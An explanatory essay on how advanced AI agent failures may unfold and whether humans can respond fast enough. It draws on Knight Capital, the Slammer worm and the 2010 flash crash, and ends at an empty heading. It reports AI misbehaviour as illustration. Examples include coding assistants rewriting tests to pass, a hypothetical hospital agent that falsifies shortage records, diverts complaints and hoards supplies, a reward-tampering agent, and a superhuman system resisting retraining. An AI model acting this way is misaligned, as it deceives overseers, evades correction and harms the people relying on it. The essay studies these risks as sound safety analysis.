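# How fast advanced AI failures could unfold, and whether disorder or inaction is the likelier failure

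## The ways a capable AI system can fail

An artificial intelligence (AI) system fails when it does something its developers or users did not want, or does not do something they were relying on. When a chatbot fails, the result is usually a bad answer, which a person can read and discard. An AI agent, usually built around a large language model, takes a task in ordinary language, decides on the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a database or a company's purchasing account, so its mistakes are actions. Some of these mistakes do harm before anyone has read the log, and others waste a few hours of computing. Researchers disagree about which kind to expect as the systems grow more capable.

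Developers train an agent's behaviour rather than writing it out line by line. They train a model on a great deal of text, then have it attempt many tasks, give each attempt a score (the reward) and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The reward is a stand-in for what the developers care about, so a model can score well without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, mentions coding assistants that rewrite a program's tests so that the program passes.

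Misalignment means that a system's goals differ from the ones its developers or users wanted it to have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces it to two sources. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right one and still get a system that learned a different one. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it chooses actions because they make certain outcomes more likely, across varied circumstances. This implies nothing about whether the system is conscious.

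### Four kinds of failure

Most failures can be classified by whether the system changes things outside itself and whether its actions serve a consistent goal.

| Kind | Acts on the world? | Consistent goal? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful failure | Yes | Yes | Consistently pursues a goal its developers or users did not want |
| Incoherent failure | Yes | No | Takes harmful or useless actions that serve no consistent goal |
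| Unproductive failure | Barely | Either | Keeps working but achieves nothing useful |
| Idle failure | No | Either | Stops acting, or acts only on itself, and leaves the world much as it was |

Suppose a large hospital uses an AI agent to order its supplies. The agent can read the stock records, write to suppliers and spend from the purchasing account. Its instructions are to keep every ward stocked without wasting money, and during training it received more reward when the records showed few shortages.

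In a purposeful failure, the agent has learned to keep *recorded* shortages low. When a ward runs out of gloves, the agent marks gloves as discontinued, so no shortage is recorded. When a nurse complains, it refiles the complaint as a delivery query. It also buys up the region's saline in case demand rises. These actions look different, but they all reduce the number of recorded shortages, and if the hospital blocked one, the agent would probably find another.

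An incoherent failure leaves a log of actions that serve no identifiable goal. The agent orders 40,000 syringes when the wards need 4,000, cancels the standing order for dialysis fluid and pays one supplier twice. If it is run again from the same records, it makes different mistakes. Such mistakes can still harm dialysis patients.

The unproductive agent compares suppliers, revises its forecast, asks for new quotes and compares the suppliers again, but never places an order. Existing agents do fail this way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which sorted more than 3,600 records of failed runs, describes agents that explore a database's structure and use up their allotted steps on analysis without running the query they were asked for.

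In an idle failure, the agent stops before the task is complete, for example by marking a job as finished after a supplier's website returns an error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists this among its standard agent failures, along with repeating the same step and continuing after the task is done. Those last two would usually count as unproductive rather than idle.

### Cases on the border

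The table groups failures by what the system does, so its order is not a ranking from worst to mildest. Suppose the hospital has let its purchasing staff go, and the agent stops on a Friday evening. By Sunday the blood bank has no collection bags and surgeons are postponing operations. The failure is still idle, but the harm it causes depends on how far people had come to rely on the system.

An AI system can also be useless because it is pursuing a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that earned more reward the fewer unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This resembles a crude form of wireheading, in which a system obtains reward by tampering with the reward signal or the sensors behind it. By the two questions, the agent's failure is idle, since it interfered only with its own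 view while the tomatoes dried out. But the agent was pursuing an unwanted goal the whole time. A hospital agent that diverts complaints to a folder it never reads is idle in the same way. If it starts locking nurses out of the complaints system, the same goal has produced a purposeful failure. So an idle failure that comes from a goal deserves more suspicion than one that comes from a crash, even when the two look identical to staff on the ward.

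Purposeful and incoherent failures are harder to tell apart from a single event. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is assigned to clear an overfull disk and erases the company's live database. The agent may still have been trying to free up space and taken an action far broader than the job allowed, or it may have dropped the job and adopted destruction as its goal. The command is the same in both cases. None of the four kinds of failure exactly fits the first case, where the agent had the right goal but its action defeated that goal. Incoherent failure is the closest, since destroying the data serves nothing the agent was otherwise working towards.

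When an agent erases a database, repeating the task would show whether the mistake is consistent or varies between runs. An agent that erases data in one run out of fifty, and does something else foolish in the others, has a different problem from an agent that erases the database every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

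### Incompetence and misalignment

The four kinds describe behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. An incompetent system cannot do what people want, while a misaligned one may be able to but has a different goal. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* illustrates this with a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim. It may instead have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not, and the child was wearing one. According to the essay, the drone that cannot aim is much safer, because it kills only by coincidence.

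Experiments with simple game-playing agents show the same split. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that could still get through unfamiliar levels but no longer pursued the coin. Earlier work had mostly studied agents that stop acting sensibly in new settings. The paper argues that a skilled agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because it can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad situations, while an agent that has lost its skill risks only accidents.

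*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds a condition that makes the distinction testable, at least in principle. A system has learned the wrong goal only if it could have achieved the intended goal in that setting but its behaviour fits a different one. If it could not have achieved the intended goal, the failure is one of capability. In the hospital example, the test is whether the agent can keep the gloves stocked when the recorded figures are removed.

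The answer matters because a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two components, one that predicts what each action would lead to and one that scores the predicted results. Better predictions help if the agent's predictions are poor, but they can make things worse if its scoring is biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong end. For example, a more accurate forecast of saline demand would fix a hospital agent that orders badly because it forecasts poorly, but it would help an agent that hoards saline to hoard more effectively.

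In practice the two causes are often hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that researchers frequently see only what a system does, not its inner workings, and that a wrong goal will often look like plain inability. It concludes that systems with wildly wrong goals would perform so badly that nobody is likely to deploy them. That seems right, but it doesn't cover systems whose wrong goals still produce what looks like good work, such as the agent with the spotless shortage figures.

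There is some direct evidence that capability and alignment vary separately. *No More, No Less* (2026) gave agents computer tasks in which files and outputs contained both useful cues and distracting instructions that the user hadn't given. A well-aligned agent uses the cues and ignores the distractions. Capability and alignment scores were only weakly linked. GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the test but had a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment score was much closer to its capability score. The test measured alignment only in the narrow sense of sticking to the user's task, but the results count against the hope that more capable systems will automatically behave better.

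Not everyone would accept the line between incompetence and misalignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, found several incompatible definitions of misalignment in use. Under a broad definition, a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible, so every error counts as misalignment. Under a narrower one, it is misaligned only if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. People who hold these two definitions can disagree about whether a piece of research does good. For example, training a model to state fewer falsehoods is progress under the broad definition, but it may be a step backwards under the narrow one unless other safeguards come with it, because it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent.

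The Thing of Things essay defines misalignment fairly broadly, and counts invented facts as misalignment because training rewarded models for guessing. One reader replied that if any departure from ideal behaviour counts, ordinary buggy software is misaligned too, and the word no longer identifies a new kind of danger. The reader has a point, and the narrower sense, a wrong goal in a system able to pursue the right one, is more useful for predicting harm. Even in that sense, misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad notes that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would technically be misaligned.

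### Disorder, and failures that allow another try

Catastrophic disorder is rapid, large-scale disruption caused by AI systems, whether or not any system intends it. Both purposeful and incoherent failures can produce it. For example, 3,000 hospitals might run the same ordering agent, and the vendor might send out a faulty update on a Friday night. If the update makes the agents hoard more, they bid against one another for the same saline, and by Monday the clinics that still order by telephone have none. If it makes the agents erratic, distributors spend the weekend processing meaningless orders and cancellations, and the clinics again have no saline. A mass stoppage could also cause catastrophic disorder if no hospital had kept staff who could take over the ordering.

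Leaving intent out of the definition of disorder also avoids a dispute over the word "accident", because disorder can then involve any amount of negligence. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum essay about existential risk ("x-risk"), argues that the word makes reckless deployment sound unforeseeable and so excuses the people responsible. A commenter replied that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

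The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, divided failures by whether humanity gets another try. A malignant failure causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so there can be at most one. All other failures are benign, including projects that run out of money and systems that never become very capable. Even a saline shortage that killed thousands of patients would be benign in this sense, because the survivors could fix the agents and start again. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that Bostrom allows for plenty of benign failures. The worry is that a system with a decisive advantage over its rivals could turn even a minor error in its goals into a malignant failure.

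A malignant failure therefore requires a good deal of success first, because a system that barely works cannot take over anything. In *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book, Katja Grace asks how to tell whether a badly designed AI would simply not work or would competently do something terrible. Grace suggests looking at the level at which the error occurs. A satellite navigation device given the wrong address will guide you smoothly to the wrong place, while one with crossed wires will more likely not work at all. By analogy, errors in specifying a goal tend to cause purposeful failure, and errors in the machinery tend to cause the other three kinds. The analogy is loose for trained systems, where one process shapes both the goal and the machinery.

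### Two meanings of "default"

People who call a failure "the default" may mean that it is the most frequent outcome, or that it is the outcome to expect without special effort to prevent it. These two claims need different evidence.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of failures from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, then asked 73 experienced users which ones they had encountered. Agents using up time and computing power without making progress was among the most common failures, and exposure of sensitive information was the least common. This suggests that unproductive failure may well be the most frequent kind. But 73 people is a small group, and they judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice, so their reports probably overrepresent mild ones.

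The forum essay on accidents uses "default" in its other sense, to mean what happens if nobody intervenes. It calls irresponsible deployment the default, "absent regulation", for any technology that can do serious harm to outsiders. This could be true even in a world where regulators always intervene.

The default failure can mean the most frequent one or the one to expect without special effort to prevent it, and the two can differ. Suppose the hospital, nervous about its purchasing account, makes the agent halt and wait for a signature whenever an order looks odd. Over a year the agent halts 300 times, often with nobody around to sign, and goes wrong in no other way. The hospital's precautions made idle failure the most frequent outcome. Without them, the agent would have spent the year hiding shortages, so purposeful failure was the default in the second sense.

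Bostrom's malignant failure is the extreme case. It can happen at most once, after any number of benign failures, so it will never be the most frequent outcome. Bostrom introduces it in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", where he asks what to expect if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, and even a large count of stalled agents does not answer that question.

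## What it means for harm to outrun the human response

Suppose the hospital's ordering agent goes wrong at midnight on a Friday. The damage it has done by Monday depends on how fast the damage grows and how long people take to stop it. Response time, or T, runs from the first harmful action to effective containment. It includes the time people take to notice the problem, understand its cause, decide what to do and do it, so a hospital with excellent monitoring still has a long T if nobody is authorised to switch the agent off.

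Harm outruns the response when it passes some limit before people contain it. The limit depends on what those people were trying to achieve. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to keep setting and revising goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate systems whose goals fit the main goal. Capacity includes reaction time, so a team with a good plan and the right tools can still lose control by reacting too slowly.

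On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The hospital has lost control of its supplies if the agent makes a mess faster than the staff can clear it up. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from safety engineering in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. A controller's job is to keep a system within bounds that engineers call safety constraints, and the controller has lost control once the system is outside them, whether or not any component broke.

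### Where the time goes

The stockbroker Knight Capital had trouble at every stage on the morning of 1 August 2012. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The program at fault was an order router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. During an update, a Knight technician copied new code to seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped this routine when an order was complete, and it never retested the routine. So when the market opened at 9:30 and orders reached the eighth server, the routine kept sending smaller orders to exchanges even after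 the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on them.

The problem should have been easy to notice, because from 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the harm began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. People take longer to notice a failure when the warnings look like routine mail, and longer still when the failure doesn't affect anything they are monitoring.

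Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account also held positions from other sources. Their monitoring tool fell behind when volume was high, and it didn't display the account's $2 million limit. People take longer to diagnose a failure when a symptom has many possible causes, and a large failure can also overload the tools they need to diagnose it.

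The delay in deciding what to do may have cost Knight the most money. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, though they could have disconnected it without knowing what was wrong. An organisation willing to switch off a system before it understands the fault can skip diagnosis, which is often the slowest part of T. But people hesitate when stopping is itself expensive, or when nobody is sure who has the authority.

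Knight tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Acting takes longer when a fault is in many places or nobody has rehearsed the remedy, and a wrong remedy can speed up the harm.

### How harm grows while people respond

If a failure does harm at a constant rate r and takes time T to stop, the total harm is rT. Knight's loss grew at a roughly constant rate, at least until the botched fix. It averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, and a response twice as fast would have saved something like half the money.

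Some failures create new sources of harm as they go, as when each infected computer infects others. The total harm is then h × 2^(T/d), where h is the harm at the start, T is the time until people respond, and d is the time the harm takes to double. If T is 10 hours, the harm multiplies by 1,024 when it doubles every hour, but by only about 1.3 when it doubles every day. Halving T to five hours cuts the 1,024 to 32 but barely changes the 1.3. Knowing that people can respond within ten hours is therefore of very little use without knowing d.

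Being able to tolerate more harm doesn't help much. If the harm doubles every hour, being able to tolerate a thousand times more gives people only about ten extra hours to respond.

Harm can't keep doubling, because the failure eventually runs out of targets. If there are K targets, a common model is the logistic curve, K / (1 + (K/h − 1) × 2^(−T/d)), which is close to doubling at first and flattens as it approaches K. In the table, each growing failure starts at one unit of harm.

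| Pattern | After 5 hours | After 10 hours | After 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, one unit an hour | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Doubling every day | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Doubling every hour | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Doubling every hour at first, 500 targets | 30 | 336 | 500 |

In the last row, cutting the response time from 40 hours to 20 would save no targets, because the failure has reached all of them by hour 20. Cutting it from 10 hours to 5 would save about 300. A team could spend years getting faster and see no benefit until T falls below the time the failure takes to reach every target.

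The Slammer worm, a small program that copied itself between computers running Microsoft database software, began spreading on 25 January 2003. It reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, put its early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000, the minimum number the worm infected, in under two and a half minutes. The actual spread slowed after about three minutes because the copies were clogging the networks they travelled through.

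People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Even a response within half an hour would have been too late. But the blocking did relieve the congestion, which had taken down parts of Bank of America's cash-machine network and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre. That harm was closer to the steady pattern, so every minute saved reduced it.

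An earlier worm, Code Red, had doubled every 37 minutes in July 2001. An hour's delay early in its spread would have let it grow about threefold, leaving uninfected machines that people could still protect. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could limit a worm as fast as Slammer. They also pointed out that the defenders had been lucky, because Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little else of importance. If it had used the channel for ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel might have done more damage than the worm.

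### Deciding in advance

A striking case of a fast response comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a US fund company set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC (the US futures regulator) and the SEC. The same company had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.

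High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and were soon passing them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes, then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds, roughly nine times the earlier pace.

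At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders can enter, change and cancel orders during such a pause, but no trades go through until the market reopens with an auction, as it does each morning. After trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

One recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, but the timing suggests that it did. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, and the regulators' staffs found that buying interest increased during those five seconds. It didn't remove the original seller, since the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

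The exchange could respond this quickly because it had decided beforehand when to pause trading. Its software checked whether prices were about to move outside a set range, and nobody had to work out why. People still had to decide whether to buy when trading resumed. In *The Five-Second Pause*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie finds it unnerving that five seconds now counts as ample time for that decision. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee later said the pause had worked well but could prove too short if major news broke.

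Automatic stops also worsened the other half of the crash, in the market for individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused separately when prices moved too far, and staff then had to work out whether their data was faulty or whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Chin and colleagues would call this insufficient capacity.

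For some shares, the only offers left were placeholders that market makers post at absurd prices when they don't want to trade. Accenture shares, which had been trading at around $40, sold for one cent, and Sotheby's shares sold for $99,999.99.

Each firm had good reason to stop, but when enough of them stopped at once, hardly any buyers were left. Their inaction did harm within minutes because other people's orders depended on those systems being active. In June 2010, the SEC responded by approving rules to make everyone stop together. All US exchanges would halt a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

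### Harm that people can undo

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades, 20,761 of them in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. No human could have vetted those trades as they happened, but cancelling them after the crash still undid part of the harm. The exchanges cancelled a trade only if its price was at least 60% away from a reference price, so an investor whose shares had sold at half their value was stuck with the sale. Some traders who thought they had picked up a bargain had their purchases cancelled.

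Reversibility can matter as much as speed. If people can undo a share u of the harm, (1 − u) times the total remains. If the hospital's agent places one wrong order and the number doubles every hour, there are 1,024 wrong orders after ten hours. Staff might cancel 99% of them on Monday, leaving about ten. In a much slower failure, the agent's mistakes might cause one patient an hour to miss dialysis. After ten hours, ten patients have missed treatments, which staff cannot undo. The slower failure is worse, so growth rates alone are not enough to compare the two.

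This simple sum leaves out the cost of undoing the harm, which can be large. Getting rid of its unwanted positions cost Knight about 7% of their combined value. The sum also treats u as fixed, but u usually shrinks with time. For example, a hospital can cancel an order only until the lorry leaves the depot. For harm of this kind, people have one deadline for stopping the failure and another for reversing what it has already done, and the second may be much later.

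Some failures would pass the second deadline before anyone noticed them. Moore and colleagues describe a hypothetical worm that spreads as fast as Slammer and then goes quiet. They estimate that, without congestion to reveal it, identifying the attack would take hours or days, and some infected machines might never be found. The worm could do further harm throughout that time, and most of the damage would come after its first ten minutes.

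### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

After studying the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why some systems are prone to such trouble. It rests on two properties, tight coupling and interactive complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines a system as tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, and as interactively complex if its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. MacKenzie points out that people need time to work out what has happened in a complex system, and they don't have that time if the system is also tightly coupled. Complexity therefore lengthens the response time, T, while coupling makes the harm grow faster.

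The flash crash had both properties. Trading programs tied the futures market to the stock market, so a fall in one reached the other almost at once. The crash also didn't require a malfunction. The fund's program sold exactly as its users had set it to, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. The trouble came from how these trading behaviors combined, which is much harder to diagnose than a broken part.

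Slammer was tightly coupled, since infected machines could reach others across the internet within seconds, but it wasn't especially complex. Administrators identified and blocked its traffic within an hour, but they had far less time than that to prevent the harm.

Knight fits the idea of a normal accident less well. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term for unpreventable failures, where everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. Knight didn't have a second technician check the update, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure. The old routine, moved counter and half-finished update did combine in a way nobody foresaw, which sounds like interactive complexity. By Perrow's standard, however, complexity and coupling made the failure worse but didn't cause it.

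Perrow concluded in 1984 that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents could be catastrophic, partly because such systems need conflicting kinds of management. They need central management because tight coupling means somebody must be able to act at once, but they also need local management by people who understand each part, because they are complex. The flash crash illustrates the problem. The futures contract traded on a single exchange, which could pause it for everyone, while US shares traded on some fifty venues, where trading paused piecemeal.

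Perrow argues that safety measures add complexity and so cause accidents of their own. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because it applies mainly to redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra protective devices. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake before anyone gets hurt. This spacing costs money because fewer aircraft fit in the same sky.

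Coupling seems to be partly a choice. Perrow recommends building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread. MacKenzie notes that nobody has tested Perrow's theory very systematically, so it is less secure than its fame suggests. It works better as a list of things to look for than as a prediction that any particular system will fail.

### Failure speed and takeoff speed

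The speed of a failure is different from takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities grow. A fast failure needs only a fast channel and something that keeps using it. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and did most of its spreading in ten minutes, without becoming any more capable in that time. The program that set off the flash crash was also simple, unlike the sophisticated ones that high-frequency traders run.

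Capabilities could also leap ahead in a few months while the resulting harm built up slowly. Barrett and colleagues note that writers on loss of control describe everything from an instantaneous takeover to an erosion lasting years. So a forecast of how fast AI will progress doesn't by itself show whether people would have time to respond to a particular failure.

Takeoff speed can still affect failure speed indirectly. In the 18 months between Code Red and Slammer, the doubling time of the fastest worms fell from 37 minutes to 8.5 seconds. Code Red had to wait for replies from the machines it contacted, while Slammer fitted into a single packet and could spread without waiting for replies. A response plan built around Code Red would have been useless against Slammer. The SEC's new trading halts came about a month after the flash crash, when the market still ran on much the same programs.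 If trading programs had improved as much in that month as worms did in 18 months, the new rules might already have been obsolete when they were introduced.

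## The argument that AI will move too fast for human control

Slammer, Knight Capital's router and the flash crash all outran people, but only briefly. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* describes something more lasting, in which events in general speed up until people no longer decide anything important. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will tend to bring very rapid change, in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
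2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
3. The pace could become so fast that people play almost no part in what happens.
4. A future that people do not help to choose is likely to be bad by their own standards.

AI Impacts, a research group, compares this to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to reach for the pedal.

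### Four kinds of speed

AI Impacts lists four versions of the argument, and they differ in what gets faster.

| What gets faster | Example | Who has to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| The actions of AI systems | An agent places thousands of orders overnight | Whoever can stop the agent |
| AI development | A new model replaces the old one before anyone has finished testing it | Safety researchers and testers |
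| Other technologies | AI designs a new weapon within months | Defence planners and diplomats |
| Social change | Employers replace staff faster than the staff can retrain | Schools, courts and welfare systems |

An automatic brake might solve the first problem, but it wouldn't help with the fourth. The second version is the closest to takeoff speed. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that highly capable systems could arrive so soon after the first serious warning shots that researchers and governments have no time to act on the warnings.

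### Will AI speed things up that much?

One AI agent can already read and write much faster than a person, and a company with enough computing power can run thousands of copies around the clock. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives rough numbers for a case in which 10,000 agents do AI research, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Together they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the agents' output. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, the share those thousand people could read would fall to about a millionth by 2030.

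The agents could also build better AI researchers, which would then do the same. Lermen models this as dC/dt = kC, where C is research capability and k is a constant. The solution is exponential growth, C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

Exponential growth like this has a constant doubling time, and AI has been growing exponentially for years. Lermen's figures imply that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, already doubles about every 3.7 months. So the equation doesn't show that automated research would be any faster than today's research. Its speed would depend on k and on whether ideas get harder to find. If progress were proportional to the square root of C instead, capability would eventually grow only with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

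Lermen acknowledges that the model assumes there are no slow experiments, data limits, hardware shortages or diminishing returns. AI Impacts raises the broader possibility that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider these bottlenecks and still find at least some speed-up plausible, which seems a safe minimum. The first version of the argument doesn't depend on a speed-up, because agents can outpace the people supervising them however slowly research goes.

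### Why less time means less control

People can check only so much work in a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. If the load, V × L, grows by a fraction g each year and C stays fixed, the reviewers fall behind after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is the initial ratio of capacity to load.

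Suppose a hospital has twice the staff time it needs to check its AI agent's orders, and the number of orders doubles every year. The staff fall behind after one year. Each time the hospital doubles its reviewers, it delays this by a year. If it instead caps orders at a number the staff can check, they never fall behind, as long as each order takes no longer to check.

Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but it fits some evidence from patent offices. Examiners with fewer hours per application search less, approve more applications and grant weaker patents. In December 2025 the Japanese patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The hospital can tell its own agent to slow down, but a patent office can't easily tell inventors to stop applying. Naito therefore limits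 the analysis to places where anyone may submit work and no mechanical check can show whether it is correct.

An obvious reply to Lermen's trillion tokens is that managers don't read everything their staff write. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time, authority and a way to change the outcome, but people needn't review every action. They can limit what a system may do without further authorisation and focus on decisions with large consequences.

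Most of the trillion tokens won't matter, but somebody has to find the ones that do. Lermen points out that a summary short enough for people to read would keep only about one part in 10,000. People would then depend on whatever wrote the summary to include what matters.

### Copies that fail together

If 3,000 hospitals replaced their purchasing managers with copies of one AI model, the same odd entry in a supplier's catalogue might fool every copy on the same night. The hospitals would then have no chance to learn from one another's mistakes, as separate managers can. Researchers call this reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one worry about it, that a worker could be rejected for every job because all the employers use the same algorithm.

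Adding more copies doesn't average away the mistakes they share. If each of n agents makes errors with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). A thousand agents with uncorrelated errors would cut the variance to a thousandth of a single agent's, but with a correlation of 0.3, about 30% remains whether there are a thousand agents or a million.

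The natural remedy is to use different models. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a team of investment agents, recommends building the agents on models from several developers, because agents that share a model can turn 21 apparently separate strategies into "a single hidden bet".

Models from different developers also make similar mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, reports that two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Real markets have features that could dampen or amplify this effect, and shared errors don't necessarily cause a crash. But the result suggests that a hospital would gain little independence by switching suppliers, and that it may gain less as models improve. *The Self Driving Portfolio*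 also recommends mixing in conventional programs that don't use a language model, which seems more reliable. An input that misleads the agent won't affect a fixed rule that rejects any order ten times the usual size.

### Why people might leave the loop

People could keep control by making AI agents wait for human approval, but waiting costs money. If one hospital's agent waits until Monday for a signature on a saline order and the neighbouring hospital's agent doesn't, the neighbour gets the saline. If each hospital shortens the wait a little whenever it loses out, people could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

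*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for assuming that people will supervise its AI systems at least as well as they supervise employees. The reviewers expect developers to relax permission checks for speed, and staff to trust the systems more over time and grow tired of alerts. Lermen similarly says that people tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds of work turn out fine.

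Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to review while leaving fewer researchers who know the systems first-hand. It could also narrow the gap, because researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to supervise, and agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which human employees wouldn't accept. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger, but they propose measurements to find out.

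Competition would lead each hospital to shorten the wait, but a rule that binds every hospital could prevent this because none would lose its place in the queue by complying. A market-wide trading halt likewise puts no trader at a disadvantage. The third premise is therefore plausible for unregulated competitors but much less plausible where someone can impose a common pause. In AI development, such a pause would have to bind rival countries, which is much harder than binding stock exchanges.

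### Would an unsteered future be bad?

The fourth premise has the least support. AI Impacts itself lists the objection that deliberate steering may not have contributed much to civilisation's survival so far. Nobody planned the industrial revolution, and people on the whole ended up richer.

People can also get what they want without being involved. A patient under anaesthetic has no say in the operation, which is fine if the surgeon is competent and wants the patient to recover. Similarly, a future run by fast AI systems might go well if their goals matched people's. The premise therefore depends heavily on the systems being misaligned, or on nobody being able to tell whether they are.

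Speed makes misalignment worse. Today, developers who find a problem can usually go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. These responses take time, and Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system might also resist them.

AI Impacts lists two more general objections. The argument also seems to apply to many technologies that turned out not to be especially dangerous, and anyone predicting something as rare as human extinction should meet a high burden of proof. Both objections are fair, but they are weaker against the claim that speed could cause a smaller catastrophe.

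### Defences that are also fast

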